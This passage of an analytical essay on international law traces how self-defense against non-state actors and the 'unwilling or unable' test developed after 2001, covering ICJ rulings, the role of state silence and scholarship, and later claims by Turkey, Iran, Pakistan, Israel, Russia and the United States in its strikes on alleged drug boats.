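Scharf does not believe the law changed in 2001. He rejects Langille's claim of instant custom and describes the response to September 11 as a Grotian moment that was "still one step away" from completion. He thinks the United States claimed too much, because the Bush doctrine did not distinguish between a government that trained and paid terrorists and one that was too weak to expel them, and it added a right of preventive self-defense. Other states feared that such a loose doctrine would excuse aggression.

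According to Scharf, two International Court of Justice rulings in 2004 and 2005 then "unquestionably set back" the new rule. The law was still unsettled when the United States began bombing Syria in 2014. The Islamic State attacks in late 2015, and the unanimous Security Council resolution that followed, completed the change. Scharf calls this change, which took fourteen years from 2001 to 2015, "almost instant custom".

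Fourteen years is fast by the old standard of thirty or forty years, but far too slow for a government that wants a legal justification during an emergency. Several American allies joined the campaign in Syria only after watching others make the same claim for years. Even the end date is partly a forecast, since Scharf wrote soon after the resolution that lawyers "will likely" come to see it as confirming the new right.

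Views inside a single government can shift faster. Kisla recalls asking senior German officials, early in his career, whether an attack by a non-state actor could trigger self-defense. They usually answered that they now thought it could, but would not have said so two or three years earlier. Private remarks are weak evidence of a state's legal position, but these suggest that views within a foreign ministry can change long before a general rule exists.

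### Kosovo as a failed precedent

No customary right of humanitarian intervention emerged from NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, although the campaign had much of what Scharf looks for in a Grotian moment. Serbian forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo, and the moral outrage was genuine. Many governments supported the campaign even though the Security Council had not authorized it, and some scholars called the campaign a watershed.

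Scharf's first explanation is that the intervening governments did not want one. Michael Matheson, then the State Department's acting legal adviser, recalled a NATO meeting about six months before the war at which the allies could not agree on a justification. A few were ready to rely on a new doctrine of humanitarian intervention, but most thought it too open-ended. So the allies settled for calling the threat of force legitimate in "unique circumstances", which Matheson described as "deliberate evasion of making a 'legal' assertion". After the war, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright called Kosovo a "unique situation", and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, also stressed that it was exceptional.

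The second obstacle came at the 2005 World Summit, where governments considered such a right openly and kept the requirement of Security Council authorization.

The Security Council has used disclaimers to avoid setting precedents. Fox, Boon and Jenkins, in *The Contributions of United Nations Security Council Resolutions*, count at least eleven resolutions on Somali piracy in which the Council said the powers it granted "shall not be considered as establishing customary international law". Its resolutions of September 2001 had no such clause, and the United States and its allies openly claimed a legal right. On this point, the case for a new rule is much stronger for Afghanistan than for Kosovo.

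### The Wall opinion

The International Court of Justice first addressed the Security Council's September 2001 resolutions when the UN General Assembly asked for the court's opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel defended the barrier as a measure against terrorism and cited those resolutions.

In the *Wall* advisory opinion of July 2004, the judges rejected this argument in a few sentences. They described Article 51 as recognizing self-defense "in the case of armed attack by one State against another State" and noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign state. They added that the threat came from territory Israel controlled, not from abroad. The first reason would rule out self-defense against any armed group acting independently of a state. The second applies only to occupied territory, and the judges did not say whether it would have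 been enough by itself.

Three members of the court criticized this reasoning. Rosalyn Higgins wrote that nothing in the text of Article 51 limits self-defense to attacks by states. Pieter Kooijmans objected that the majority had ignored the "new element" in the Council's resolutions, which recognized self-defense without mentioning an attack by a state. The third was Thomas Buergenthal, according to *Save in the Common Interest* (Stahn 2025), a review of self-defense against terrorism.

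### Congo v. Uganda

In December 2005 the court decided *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a case much closer to the post-2001 claims. Uganda had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and argued that it was defending itself against rebels who attacked from there. The judges rejected the self-defense claim because they found "no satisfactory proof" that the Congolese government was directly or indirectly involved in the rebels' attacks. They added that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's limits.

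The court then declined to decide whether modern law allows self-defense against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces". Kooijmans and another judge, Bruno Simma, regretted that it had not used the case to refine its 1986 position. Kooijmans thought it "unreasonable" to deny a state the right to defend itself "merely because there is no attacker State". Simma argued that the Security Council's 2001 resolutions affirmed that large-scale attacks by non-state actors can be armed attacks.

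Scharf reads both rulings as requiring attribution to a state, while Stahn thinks the court may never have fully ruled out self-defense against independent groups. Stahn's reading fits the wording of the Congo judgment better, because the judges expressly left the question open. Scharf also relies on the rulings in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He uses them to explain why the new rule took another decade, which requires reading them broadly, yet he distinguishes them from strikes on terrorists abroad because one concerned occupied territory and the other a campaign across much of a country. The rulings may still have made governments more cautious than their holdings required.

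### How general the support was

Brunnée and Toope disagree with Scharf about the unwilling-or-unable test, but they agree with him that even the more basic change, the acceptance of self-defense against non-state actors, took well over a decade. They wrote in 2018 that states now widely accept such self-defense, and they called this a significant change since 2001. They also noted that until the rise of Islamic State there was still considerable support for the older view that only an attack attributable to a state justifies self-defense.

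They deny that the test itself became law, because its few supporters were mostly Western. They found that no country in Africa, Latin America, or central or east Asia had joined the debate except through the Non-Aligned Movement's joint statements. Some governments from these regions joined in 2021, at the Security Council's informal meeting.

Brunnée and Toope also examine the supporters' wording. The United States and its closest followers wrote that states "must be able" to defend themselves against groups in such countries. They take "must" as a sign that this was an argument about what the law should allow, since a legal claim would have used "can". That is a lot to infer from one verb, especially since the American letter went on to cite the inherent right under Article 51.

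They also object that the test does not work well as law. They borrow criteria from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that legal rules should be general, clear, consistent with each other and possible to obey. They ask whether France could have used force in Belgium after the Paris attacks because the Belgian authorities had failed to stop the plotters. If nobody would accept that, the test applies only to weak countries and is not a general rule. A willing but weak government also has no way to comply with the test.

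Brunnée and Toope, in discussing clarity, quote Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Chayes later explained that the United States had not claimed self-defense against the Soviet missiles because that would have meant accepting a right to respond to threatening deployments even when no attack was imminent. Each state could then have decided for itself when to use force, and others would have had no standard for criticizing the decision.

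These are good reasons for governments to reject the test, but they do not prove that it falls outside customary law. International law has many vague rules, including proportionality, and others that burden weak states more than strong ones. The lack of general support for the test is a stronger objection to its status as custom.

General support matters more because the ban on force is a peremptory norm, which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as one accepted by the international community of states "as a whole." If a wider exception for self-defense modifies the ban, it needs the same acceptance, so a few powerful states cannot create it, however quickly they act. Tams avoids this obstacle by treating the exception as open to ordinary interpretation. Kisla thinks a new custom is arguable and considers whether peremptory norms could limit it.

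### Reinterpreting Article 51

Perhaps no new custom was necessary, because states could have come to read Article 51 of the UN Charter more broadly without amending it. Scharf disagrees, because he thinks the phrase "inherent right" in that article leaves the scope of self-defense to custom. But most governments that used force after 2001 cited Article 51 in their letters to the Security Council and presented their operations as applications of the Charter.

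Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters must take account of later practice in applying a treaty if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties" about its meaning. No minimum time is necessary, so such a reinterpretation could in theory happen faster than a new custom. But nearly every country is a party to the Charter, and although silence can sometimes count as agreement, an open objection from any of them would show that the parties don't all agree.

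The text of Article 51 supports narrow claims of self-defense better than wide ones. It doesn't specify who the attacker must be, so self-defense against a non-state actor requires no new wording. The unwilling-or-unable test is harder to find in the text, and Stahn describes the American position as a reinterpretation that adds an element with no express basis in the article. A right of preventive self-defense is the hardest to reconcile with the article, which applies "if an armed attack occurs".

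At the 2005 World Summit, governments jointly reaffirmed that the UN Charter's provisions are "sufficient to address the full range of threats" to peace. Brunnée and Toope read this as a rejection of the Bush administration's claim to preventive self-defense. The statement is less conclusive than that, because the United States could agree to it while believing that the Charter already allowed what it wanted. Clearer evidence comes from the Non-Aligned Movement's 2016 declaration, in which 120 states opposed any reinterpretation of the Charter. Given their opposition, states can't agree on a new reading of the contested parts for now.

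### The debate since the Gaza war

The argument reopened when Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Tsagourias finds that none of the usual rules of attribution would make the attacks the act of a state. No government was shown to have controlled Hamas, and neither Iran's reported congratulations nor the Palestinian Authority's silence amounted to adopting the attacks. If self-defense required attribution, he argues, victims of such attacks would usually be "legally paralysed".

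Tsagourias's solution does not depend on any change after 2001. He treats self-defense as an independent right that arises from an armed attack, whoever commits it, and not as an exception to the ban on force between states. The host state's rights then become a separate matter. Under the law of state responsibility, lawful self-defense can excuse breaches of other obligations, and he uses this rule to excuse "incidental violations" of the host's sovereignty. This is the weakest step in his argument, because when aircraft bomb a camp inside another country, the violation of that country's territory is hardly incidental to the operation. He still has to explain why an innocent host should bear it.

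In 2003 Stahn predicted that Article 51 would become the basic norm for force by individual states against terrorists, and by 2025 he thought this had come true "to some extent". He had also hoped that the Security Council would keep recognizing the right of self-defense before states acted on it, as it did in September 2001. Instead, the Council's later reactions have been inconsistent and have usually come after the bombing began.

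Stahn finds four views of self-defense in the debate over Gaza. Some governments and lawyers still require an attack attributable to a state. Others accept self-defense against any sufficiently grave attack. Those in the middle accept it against groups that resemble states, such as Islamic State when it ruled territory. The most skeptical writers doubt that self-defense is a suitable response to terrorism at all. Stahn expects states to keep claiming self-defense against non-state actors and argues for stricter limits on these claims.

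The table gives the main propositions, the dates on which their standing turned, and how far states and lawyers accepted them by 2026.

| Proposition | Key dates | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Custom can form quickly if practice is extensive and virtually uniform | 1969 | Widely accepted |
| Custom can form from *opinio juris* alone | 1965 | Mostly rejected |
| A non-state actor can commit an armed attack | 2001, 2005, 2015 | Widely accepted, with some dissent; left open by the International Court of Justice |
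| A victim state may act without consent where the host has lost control of territory to the group | 2015 | Contested |
| A victim state may act without consent wherever the host is unwilling or unable to stop the group | 2014, 2016, 2021 | Contested, with open opposition |
| A state may use force against an imminent attack | 1945, 2004 | Accepted by many states, rejected by others |
| A state may use preventive force | 1981, 2002, 2005, 2026 | Rejected as law by most states and lawyers, though some governments tolerated it against Iran |

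## How silence and scholarship were counted as support

In the more generous of the two main counts, Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks found thirteen states that endorsed the unwilling-or-unable test, three of them only implicitly. Most of the United Nations' 193 members have never taken a position on the test. Lawyers who favor a wider right of self-defense sometimes treat this silence as consent. They also rely on scholarship that describes the test as established law, but critics complain that much of this scholarship cites other scholars rather than states.

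### When silence counts as acceptance

Lawyers speak of acquiescence when a state's silence counts as acceptance of a legal claim. Under conclusion 10 of the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), a failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence of *opinio juris* if states were "in a position to react" and "the circumstances called for some reaction". In December 2018 the UN General Assembly took note of the conclusions and attached them to its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018). They are not binding, but governments and scholars on both sides rely on them.

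According to the commission's commentary, a practice may call for a reaction when it affects the silent state's own rights or interests, usually for the worse. A state is in a position to react if it had enough time and ability to respond and either knew of the practice or must have known because it was so public. Even then, the state may have another explanation for its silence. A new rule needs "broad and representative acceptance, together with no or little objection", but not every state's consent.

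Danae Azaria, a London law professor who directs a research project on the subject, adds that the claim itself must be clear and consistent. In *State silence in international law*, a talk to European governments' legal advisers, Azaria (2026) asks what a silent state would be accepting if the states using force gave different justifications. In the coalition's letters on Syria, the United States, Germany and France each gave a different justification, so silence in response can hardly show acceptance of the American test in particular. It is better evidence for the one proposition the letters shared, that states may defend themselves against a non-state actor.

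It is less clear who has to object. The host state obviously does. Beyond that, Azaria would look for a reaction mainly from members of the Security Council, states that join its debates and perhaps states in the region. She does not think every state must protest or lose the rule, even though every state is owed respect for the ban on force. She argues that a right to complain does not create a duty to complain, and that if it did, the rules that protect everyone would be the easiest to erode.

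Azaria's project also includes an anonymous survey of government legal advisers on this question. They disagreed about whether a state that is not directly involved should react, and some did not know. She does not say how many advisers responded, and nobody from the Asian and Pacific group had replied. Still, if government lawyers are unsure whether a state's silence has legal consequences, it is risky to treat that silence as a legal decision.

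### How Article 51 letters reach other states

A government that reports its use of force under Article 51 normally writes to the president of the Security Council. The letter becomes a public document, often within days, but the UN does not send it to every member. In *An Insider's View of the Life-Cycle of Self-Defense Reports* (Just Security, 2019), Pablo Arrocha, then a legal adviser at Mexico's UN mission, explained how hard the letters are to find.

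To find a letter in the UN's document database, a delegate basically needs its reference number, its title or the state concerned, all of which appear in the letter itself. The UN also emails a daily list of new Security Council documents, but it is ordered by number, and many documents have titles such as "Letter dated 12 March 2019" that don't indicate the subject. A delegate would therefore have to open every document every day. The Council's official record of its practice, the *Repertoire*, was about two years behind. Arrocha found it most effective to ask friendly colleagues for copies. A year later, in Just Security's *The Time has Come to Have a Conversation at the U.N*, he reported that this was still true.

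Azaria would presume that states outside the Security Council know of a letter only once it appears in the *Repertoire*. On that view, silence could not count against most governments until long after the bombing started.

This argument is much weaker for well-known operations. Foreign ministries didn't need a letter to learn that the United States was bombing Syria in September 2014, and lawyers were soon discussing the American justification in public. The press seldom covers smaller operations, so ignorance is a better excuse for silence about the many letters that report them.

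The letters also vary widely. Security Council Report, a think tank that follows the Council, gives recent examples in Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025). When Cambodia and Thailand fought on their border in July 2025, both wrote to the Council to claim self-defense, but only Thailand cited Article 51. India sent no formal report after its strikes in Pakistan that May, although its officials had used the language of self-defense. The Council has no fixed way of responding to the letters. Its members' legal advisers usually discuss them informally, and if the Council does meet, discussion of the political crisis tends to leave little room for the legal claim.

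*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a study from Harvard Law School, contains the largest collection of these letters. It catalogues more than 400 communications in which states claimed self-defense between October 1945 and the end of 2018. It concludes that no amount of silence has a clear legal effect by itself, that only what it calls "qualified silence" may contribute to one, and that lawyers should not lightly presume that a state's silence is qualified.

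A summary of the study *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* lists military actions for which scholars have given silence some legal significance, from Israel's 1976 hostage rescue at Entebbe, in Uganda, to the campaign against Islamic State in Syria. The study found that scholars who rely on silence more often than not do so to support a wider right to use force. The list also includes Colombia's 2008 raid into Ecuador, which the Organization of American States condemned, so what looks like silence can depend on whose reactions a scholar counts.

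The study defines silence as the lack of a "publicly discernible" response, so a government that protested privately to an American ambassador would count as silent. The definition is reasonable, because researchers cannot count responses they don't know about, but it means that some governments recorded as silent may have objected.

### Mexico's position paper and the collective statements

Mexico's position paper on Article 51 (Mexico 2025, UN document A/79/719–S/2025/26) argues in detail against treating silence as consent. It applies the International Law Commission's two conditions and argues that many states did not meet them, because letters invoking Article 51 are hard to find and small missions lack the staff to search for them. Mexico concludes that these states' silence is neither acquiescence nor a step toward a new custom.

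The paper counts at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021, or about twenty a year. Lewis and colleagues' catalogue averages between five and six a year from 1945 to 2018. The difference is large, though the two counts may use different methods. Mexico also lists reports that the Security Council did not discuss at any meeting: ten in 2020, seven in 2021, one in 2022 and four in 2023. These numbers are fairly low, perhaps because the Council usually holds some meeting about a war that produces such reports, but it does not necessarily examine the legal claim at that meeting.

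Mexico's strongest evidence comes from its attempts to start a debate. It raised the subject in 2018 in a General Assembly committee on the UN Charter, which is open to all members and decides by consensus. Since 2022 it has repeatedly proposed an agenda item on Article 51. A minority of states blocked the item, and Mexico says all of them had invoked the unwilling-or-unable test, though it does not name them. If its account is right, these governments can hardly cite other states' silence as support while blocking the discussion in which those states would respond.

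Mexico insists that only an attack attributable to a state triggers self-defense. It warns that governments could apply the test arbitrarily to weak and postcolonial countries, and could call almost any group a "non-state actor". But it overstates its support in the case law by citing the 2005 *Congo v. Uganda* judgment as confirming a ban on force against non-state actors without the host state's consent. The judges had expressly left open whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces give rise to a right of self-defense.

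Mexico also cites the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, but the position it attributes to them is a rejection of anticipatory self-defense, which is a separate issue from self-defense against independent armed groups. According to Just Security, the movement reaffirmed in January 2024 that an armed attack must occur before a state may defend itself. The 33-member Community of Latin American and Caribbean States addressed a more closely related issue in October 2018, when it expressed concern about the growing number of Article 51 letters on counterterrorism and asked for an open debate. It did not say whether self-defense against an independent armed group is lawful.

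These statements are too general to prove that every member rejects the test, but they make it hard to say that the same governments quietly accepted it. Mexico (2021) convened an informal Security Council meeting that February and reported in its summary that most participating states did not think silence should count as acquiescence in claims of self-defense.

### The case for expecting protest

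International courts have often assumed, reasonably, that a government will defend a rule it cares about. In a 1951 dispute over Norway's fishing limits, the International Court of Justice held Britain's long silence against it, partly because Britain, as a maritime power, had an obvious interest in such limits. Azaria finds that courts have rarely accepted political or economic excuses for silence. But most of these cases were territorial disputes between two countries, each of which knew what it stood to lose.

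Opponents of the unwilling-or-unable test have had plenty of time to object since 2014, and Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba have done so. Mexico has campaigned publicly since 2018, so UN delegations can no longer easily say that they were unaware of the issue. The longer other governments say nothing specific about the test, the less convincing it is to explain their silence as ignorance.

But a state that knows about a legal claim may stay silent without agreeing with it. A small state may depend on American aid or protection, or not want a quarrel over someone else's war. In 2014 the Dutch government expressed understanding for the American strikes in Syria, but told its parliament that there was "no international consensus" on their legal basis and confined its own forces to Iraq. Tom Ruys, a scholar of self-defense, quotes the government's letter to parliament in a discussion at Opinio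 Juris. The government's tolerance at that time was not legal acceptance, although the Netherlands later joined the operations in Syria.

Because the ban on force is a peremptory norm, Azaria would require especially strong evidence before inferring a change from silence, such as a General Assembly debate in which a broad group of states made clear and consistent claims. This seems right, and no such debate has taken place. She also warns that even when silence is not acceptance, a rule may eventually fall out of use if states stop objecting to repeated violations. She sees no sign that the ban on force is close to that point.

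### The dispute over Deeks's article

In *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test*, published on Opinio Juris, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller criticized a draft of Deeks's article on the test. He pointed out that Deeks asserts in the abstract that international law "traditionally requires" a victim state to apply the test, but concedes in a footnote that she found no state clearly following it out of legal obligation.

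Heller also thought Deeks had ignored contrary examples. The Security Council condemned Israel's 1985 raid on Tunis, and the United States strongly criticized Iran's attacks on Kurdish fighters in Iraq in the 1980s.

By 2015 other scholars were citing Deeks's article as proof of state practice. The German lawyer Claus Kress called practice "remarkably consistent" with the "unwilling or unable" test and credited Deeks with showing this. Heller replied in *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test*, published on Opinio Juris, that Deeks's discussion of non-state actors filled about two pages and named only two states that had officially endorsed the test, Britain and the United States.

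Less than three weeks later, Heller found an article on American targeted killing that began a sentence with "state practice indicates" and supported it with a single footnote citing Deeks. For further support, the article relied on other scholars, two reports by UN experts and the Bethlehem Principles, none of which is state practice. Heller described a chain in which one article asserts a doctrine, the next cites the first, and eventually everyone forgets that the first never showed that states accepted the doctrine.

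Heller then had to correct a claim of his own, having made much the same mistake he was criticizing in others. He had relied on a book by Ruys to say that the Arab League formally rejected the test when Israel fought Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006. Ruys replied that he had written only that the League condemned Israeli aggression, and Heller agreed to stop making the claim.

Deeks has a reasonable defense. In the same footnote, she wrote that she had found no state rejecting the test either, and that it was the right starting point for developing the law because it appeared often in practice. Her main purpose was to give content to a phrase that governments already used. She disclosed the weakness in her evidence, and later writers who did not mention that weakness are responsible for their own claims.

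Deeks and her supporters also derive the test from necessity. Heller answers that this assumes a right of self-defense against independent groups, which is the point in dispute. Ruys offers the 2006 Lebanon war as a precedent. He thinks most governments accepted in principle Israel's right to respond to Hezbollah because Lebanon could not control the group, but he concedes that none expressly endorsed the test in the Security Council.

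Heller is right that a citation to Deeks cannot prove that the "unwilling or unable" test is customary law. But scholars did not invent the test. Israel, Turkey and American officials had used similar language before her article appeared, and Philip Alston, a UN expert, had already described the test as law in a report on targeted killings. Former government lawyers such as Deeks and Daniel Bethlehem put official arguments into a systematic form that other lawyers could then cite.

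Scholars can also read the test into statements that do not contain it. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Identifying customary international law from the ivory tower* (2019), Shpetim Bajrami gives the example of Chachko and Deeks, who counted the American position on Afghanistan in 2001 as support for the test. But the American letter to the Security Council relied on the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda, not on a mere failure to stop it.

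### Opposition among scholars

After 2001, many scholars moved toward a wider right of self-defense. De Hoogh (2016), in *Restrictivist Reasoning on the Ratione Personae Dimension of Armed Attacks*, describes how they replaced the requirement that an attack be attributable to a state with looser links such as harboring, complicity or unwillingness to act. He complains that few of them explained the method of interpretation they used to reach this position.

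In 2016 more than 200 international lawyers signed a plea against the "abusive invocation" of self-defense as a response to terrorism. They argued that a state's failure to stop terrorists on its territory, despite its efforts, does not justify bombing it without its consent. Like Deeks's article, the plea does not settle the law, but it shows that international lawyers had not reached a consensus.

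Critics from the Global South, and scholars who draw on its history, object to the assumptions behind the unwilling-or-unable test. Tzouvala (2015), in *TWAIL and the “Unwilling or Unable” Doctrine*, compares it to the nineteenth-century "standard of civilization", under which Western lawyers granted a country full legal equality only if they considered it civilized. Under the test, a country's protection from force similarly depends on whether another state thinks it governs its territory adequately. TWAIL stands for Third World Approaches to International Law, a school that studies how the law has served colonial power.

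The comparison captures how unequal the test is in practice, though a state that invokes it must claim to be responding to an attack. Tzouvala also recognizes that, unlike in the nineteenth century, decolonization has spread sovereignty far beyond the West, and that resistance to the test has been widespread. Her argument is therefore evidence against reading the silence of poorer countries as consent.

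Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg's 2024 article in the *Journal on the Use of Force and International Law* traces the history of the test from a Global South perspective. Its title includes the phrases "bombable geographies" and "international Monroe". The latter refers to the Monroe Doctrine, by which the United States claimed a special role in the Western Hemisphere. Mexico takes its definition of the test from this article.

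One of the test's early precedents shows why its history is contentious. President James Monroe sent a ship to expel marauders from Amelia Island, then Spanish territory, because Spain was not "able or willing" to do so, as Oppenheim later put it. Ruys cites the incident to show that the idea is old. But it also shows a stronger state deciding for itself that a weaker government had lost control, so the test's age is a poor argument that it is fair.

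### The weight of scholarly writing

Scholars' writings have a modest formal role. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists the teachings of the most highly qualified writers as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law. These writings can help a judge find and assess what states have done, but they do not create rules. The International Law Commission advises caution because writers may describe the law as they would like it to be, or reflect a national point of view. It recommends consulting writers from different regions and legal systems, and judging a work by its quality rather than its author's reputation.

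Only a state can acquiesce in a change to its legal rights, so scholars could not have acquiesced in the wider right of self-defense. They also did not stay silent. Some endorsed the test, some thought it was emerging, and others publicly opposed it.

Scholarship can still affect the law indirectly. Lewis and colleagues point out that courts cite it and government lawyers rely on it in their memoranda. A legal adviser with a few hours to justify a military operation may find several articles that call a doctrine established, but no collection of the objections. If the government then adopts the doctrine in a letter to the Security Council, an argument that began in a law journal becomes a state's official claim, and other governments have to decide whether to answer it.

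## What the wider right has cost, and who else has used it

Once a government makes a legal argument in public, others can copy it. In 2016 Scharf wrote in The Conversation that "any nation" could now use force against deadly non-state actors in a country that was unable or unwilling to suppress them. He thought states would probably extend the argument from terrorists to rebels, pirates and drug cartels. Besides Islamic State, he counted 58 groups on the State Department's terrorist list, headquartered in 35 countries.

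Scharf also set limits on the right, which have held up less well than his forecast. Only a mass attack that killed hundreds of people would trigger it. The victim state could attack the group but not the host state or its army, unless the host state effectively controlled the group. Necessity, proportionality and the duty to spare civilians still applied.

### Turkey, Iran and Pakistan

Turkey followed the American argument most closely. In July 2015 it told the Security Council that Syria was neither able nor willing to stop threats from its territory. It sent troops into northern Syria in 2016, 2018 and 2019 and reported each operation under Article 51. The first operation was directed partly at Islamic State, while the other two mainly targeted the YPG, a Kurdish militia that Turkey considers a branch of the PKK. The YPG supplied many of the ground troops for the American campaign against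 Islamic State, so Turkey was attacking an American partner under the same legal argument that the United States used for that campaign.

Turkey did not show that the YPG had carried out an attack on the scale Scharf required, and it kept control of a strip of Syrian territory, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement of necessity. It also continued its older campaign against the PKK in Iraq despite Baghdad's protests. In July 2022, shells killed nine people at a holiday resort near Zakho. Iraq blamed Turkey and complained to the Security Council. Turkey denied responsibility.

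Iran attacked Iranian Kurdish opposition groups in northern Iraq in 2022 after demanding that Iraq disarm them. Iraq agreed to do so in March 2023. This sequence resembles the one Deeks described. Iran departed from it in January 2024, when it fired missiles at a house in the Iraqi city of Erbil that it called an Israeli spy base. Iraq denied that the base existed. Even by Iran's account, the target belonged to a foreign state, so the argument about armed groups did not apply.

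A day later, Iran struck Jaish al-Adl, a Sunni militant group, inside Pakistan. Iran's foreign minister said the missiles had hit only Iranian terrorists and no Pakistani citizens, but Pakistan reported that two children were killed. On January 18, Pakistan bombed Baloch separatists in Iran. It complained that the separatists had havens in "ungoverned spaces" in Iran and that Iran had not acted on its warnings.

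Iran and Pakistan both borrowed the distinction between an armed group and the state hosting it, and each said it respected the other's sovereignty even as it bombed the other's territory. Neither was responding to an attack that had killed hundreds; the December 2023 attack that Iran blamed on Jaish al-Adl killed eleven police officers. Pakistan struck back within two days, as Deeks had warned a host state might. The two countries then stopped and soon sent their ambassadors back, so the strikes did not lead to the war that critics of the test had feared.

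Pakistan's strikes in Afghanistan have lasted longer, recurring since 2022. The Taliban regained power there in 2021, and Pakistan accuses them of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, a separate group that attacks Pakistani soldiers and civilians. Taliban officials said strikes in December 2024 killed 46 people, most of them women and children. By October 2025 the dispute had led to open fighting between the two countries' forces.

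Pakistan made the same harboring argument against the Taliban that the United States had made in 2001. It could point to years of attacks and to the Taliban's refusal of its demands, but it had no single attack comparable to September 11 and no Security Council resolution recognizing its right of self-defense. It had also protested against the American raid on bin Laden in 2011.

### Israel in Syria and Russia in Ukraine

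For about a decade, Israel bombed Iranian forces in Syria and weapons on their way to Hezbollah, often without acknowledging the strikes. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Israel moved troops into a UN-monitored buffer zone and bombed hundreds of Syrian military sites in a few days. It told the Security Council that its measures at the border were limited and temporary. Israeli officials said they wanted to keep the old army's weapons from extremists.

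Israel borrowed the idea that a threatened state may act where a government has lost control. The rest of the argument did not apply, because the new authorities had not attacked Israel and much of the bombing destroyed the host state's own ships, aircraft and missiles, which Scharf's second limit was supposed to protect. The reasoning is closer to a case for preventive force, since Israel feared what someone might later do with the weapons.

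Russia reported its invasion of Ukraine under Article 51 on February 24, 2022, by sending the Security Council the text of a speech by President Vladimir Putin. He claimed to be helping the "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk, separatist regions that Russia had recognized as states three days earlier. He also described NATO's expansion as a threat to Russia's existence.

The unwilling-or-unable test played no part in Russia's case for invading Ukraine in 2022, because Russia's target was the Ukrainian state. Russia borrowed more loosely from the American argument for defending a partner that was not a state. The United States had used that argument when it attacked Syrian government troops in 2017 and 2018 to protect the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led coalition. Russia also claimed to be defending an armed separatist movement against the country's government, but it first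 recognized the movement's territory as two states so that it could call the war collective self-defense. The American strikes were brief and responded to advancing troops, while Russia tried to conquer Kyiv.

In his speech, Putin listed Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Syria as places where Western states had used force without a proper legal basis. He used those wars more to attack his critics' standing than as precedents. He persuaded few governments. In March 2022 the General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore the invasion of Ukraine.

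### The strikes on alleged drug boats

Scharf's forecast about cartels came true in September 2025, when the United States began destroying boats that it said were smuggling drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Previously, the Coast Guard had stopped such boats, arrested the crews and seized the cargo. By December 1, 2026, the campaign had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026).

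The administration took much of its language from the war on al-Qaeda. The most detailed account of what it borrowed is *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law. After the first strike, President Trump wrote to Congress that he was acting because of the "inability or unwillingness of some states in the region" to deal with the threat. His officials called the cartels "non-state armed groups" and the crews "unlawful combatants", and told the Security Council that the strikes were consistent with Article 51. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called the cartels "the 'Al Qaeda' of our hemisphere".

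The administration drew other parts of its argument from the same source. It relied on the "cumulative effects" of the cartels' hostile acts, which is accumulation-of-events reasoning. A White House spokesperson, quoted in Just Security, also invoked "the collective self-defense of other nations", but Anderson and Orpett (2025) point out in *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* that the administration did not name any state that had asked for such help. Two officials told The Intercept (2025) that a classified Justice Department opinion treats the drugs as lawful targets because their sale earns money for the cartels. The United States had previously applied the same theory to armed groups it was already fighting, although other countries dispute it.

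The administration could not point to an armed attack by drug smugglers, who sell a product, whereas al-Qaeda and Islamic State had killed people with bombs and guns. The United States has long set a lower threshold for an armed attack than most states, but Anderson and Orpett note that even its definition required physical injury or damage like that from a weapon. The Justice Department's lawyers reportedly compared fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, to a chemical weapon. The comparison is weak because users buy the drug willingly, addiction aside, and smugglers do not want to kill their customers.

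The unwilling-or-unable test did not fit either, because these boats were in international waters, where there is no host state. Killing the crews was not necessary, because the Coast Guard was still intercepting boats and American drug seizures were at a record pace. The factual claims used to justify the killings were also doubtful. According to the case report, fentanyl enters the United States mainly over the Mexican border, while most boats in the Caribbean carry Colombian cocaine bound for Europe. An American intelligence assessment had described one of the targeted gangs, Tren de Aragua, as a loose collection of local cells, which makes it hard to treat as an organized army.

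The label of war also changed what the military could do to survivors. About 41 minutes after the first strike on September 2, 2025, American forces fired again and killed two men clinging to the wreck. The law of armed conflict protects the shipwrecked. The admiral in command reportedly testified that the men could have been rescued and gone on trafficking the cocaine still aboard. Anderson and Orpett reply that almost any shipwrecked fighter might be rescued and return to the fight, so this reasoning would eliminate the protection.

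Foreign governments criticized the operations much more than they had the bombing of Syria. Venezuela, Colombia, Mexico and China objected. France's foreign minister said the operations "violate international law", and the European Union's foreign policy chief found no legal justification for them. Several states stopped sharing related intelligence with the United States. *Attacking Drug Boats* (Corn and Watkin, 2025) describes the legal condemnation as "near-unanimous". The United States made the argument it had used against al-Qaeda, but without the facts that had supported it then, and other governments did not accept it.

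The administration's legal claims still had practical uses. Three officials told The Intercept that the secret opinion on the boat strikes was meant to protect service members from prosecution. The Institute for Policy Studies' *What Did the U.S. Attack on Venezuela Cost?* finds that classifying cartels as terrorists "paved the way" for a larger American force in the region. In January 2026 the United States used that force to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that killed about 75 people, according to the National Priorities Project, a federal budget research group. The administration published its legal memorandum on the raid almost at once, Just Security reported, but kept the opinion on the boat strikes secret.

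### The American authorization of 2001

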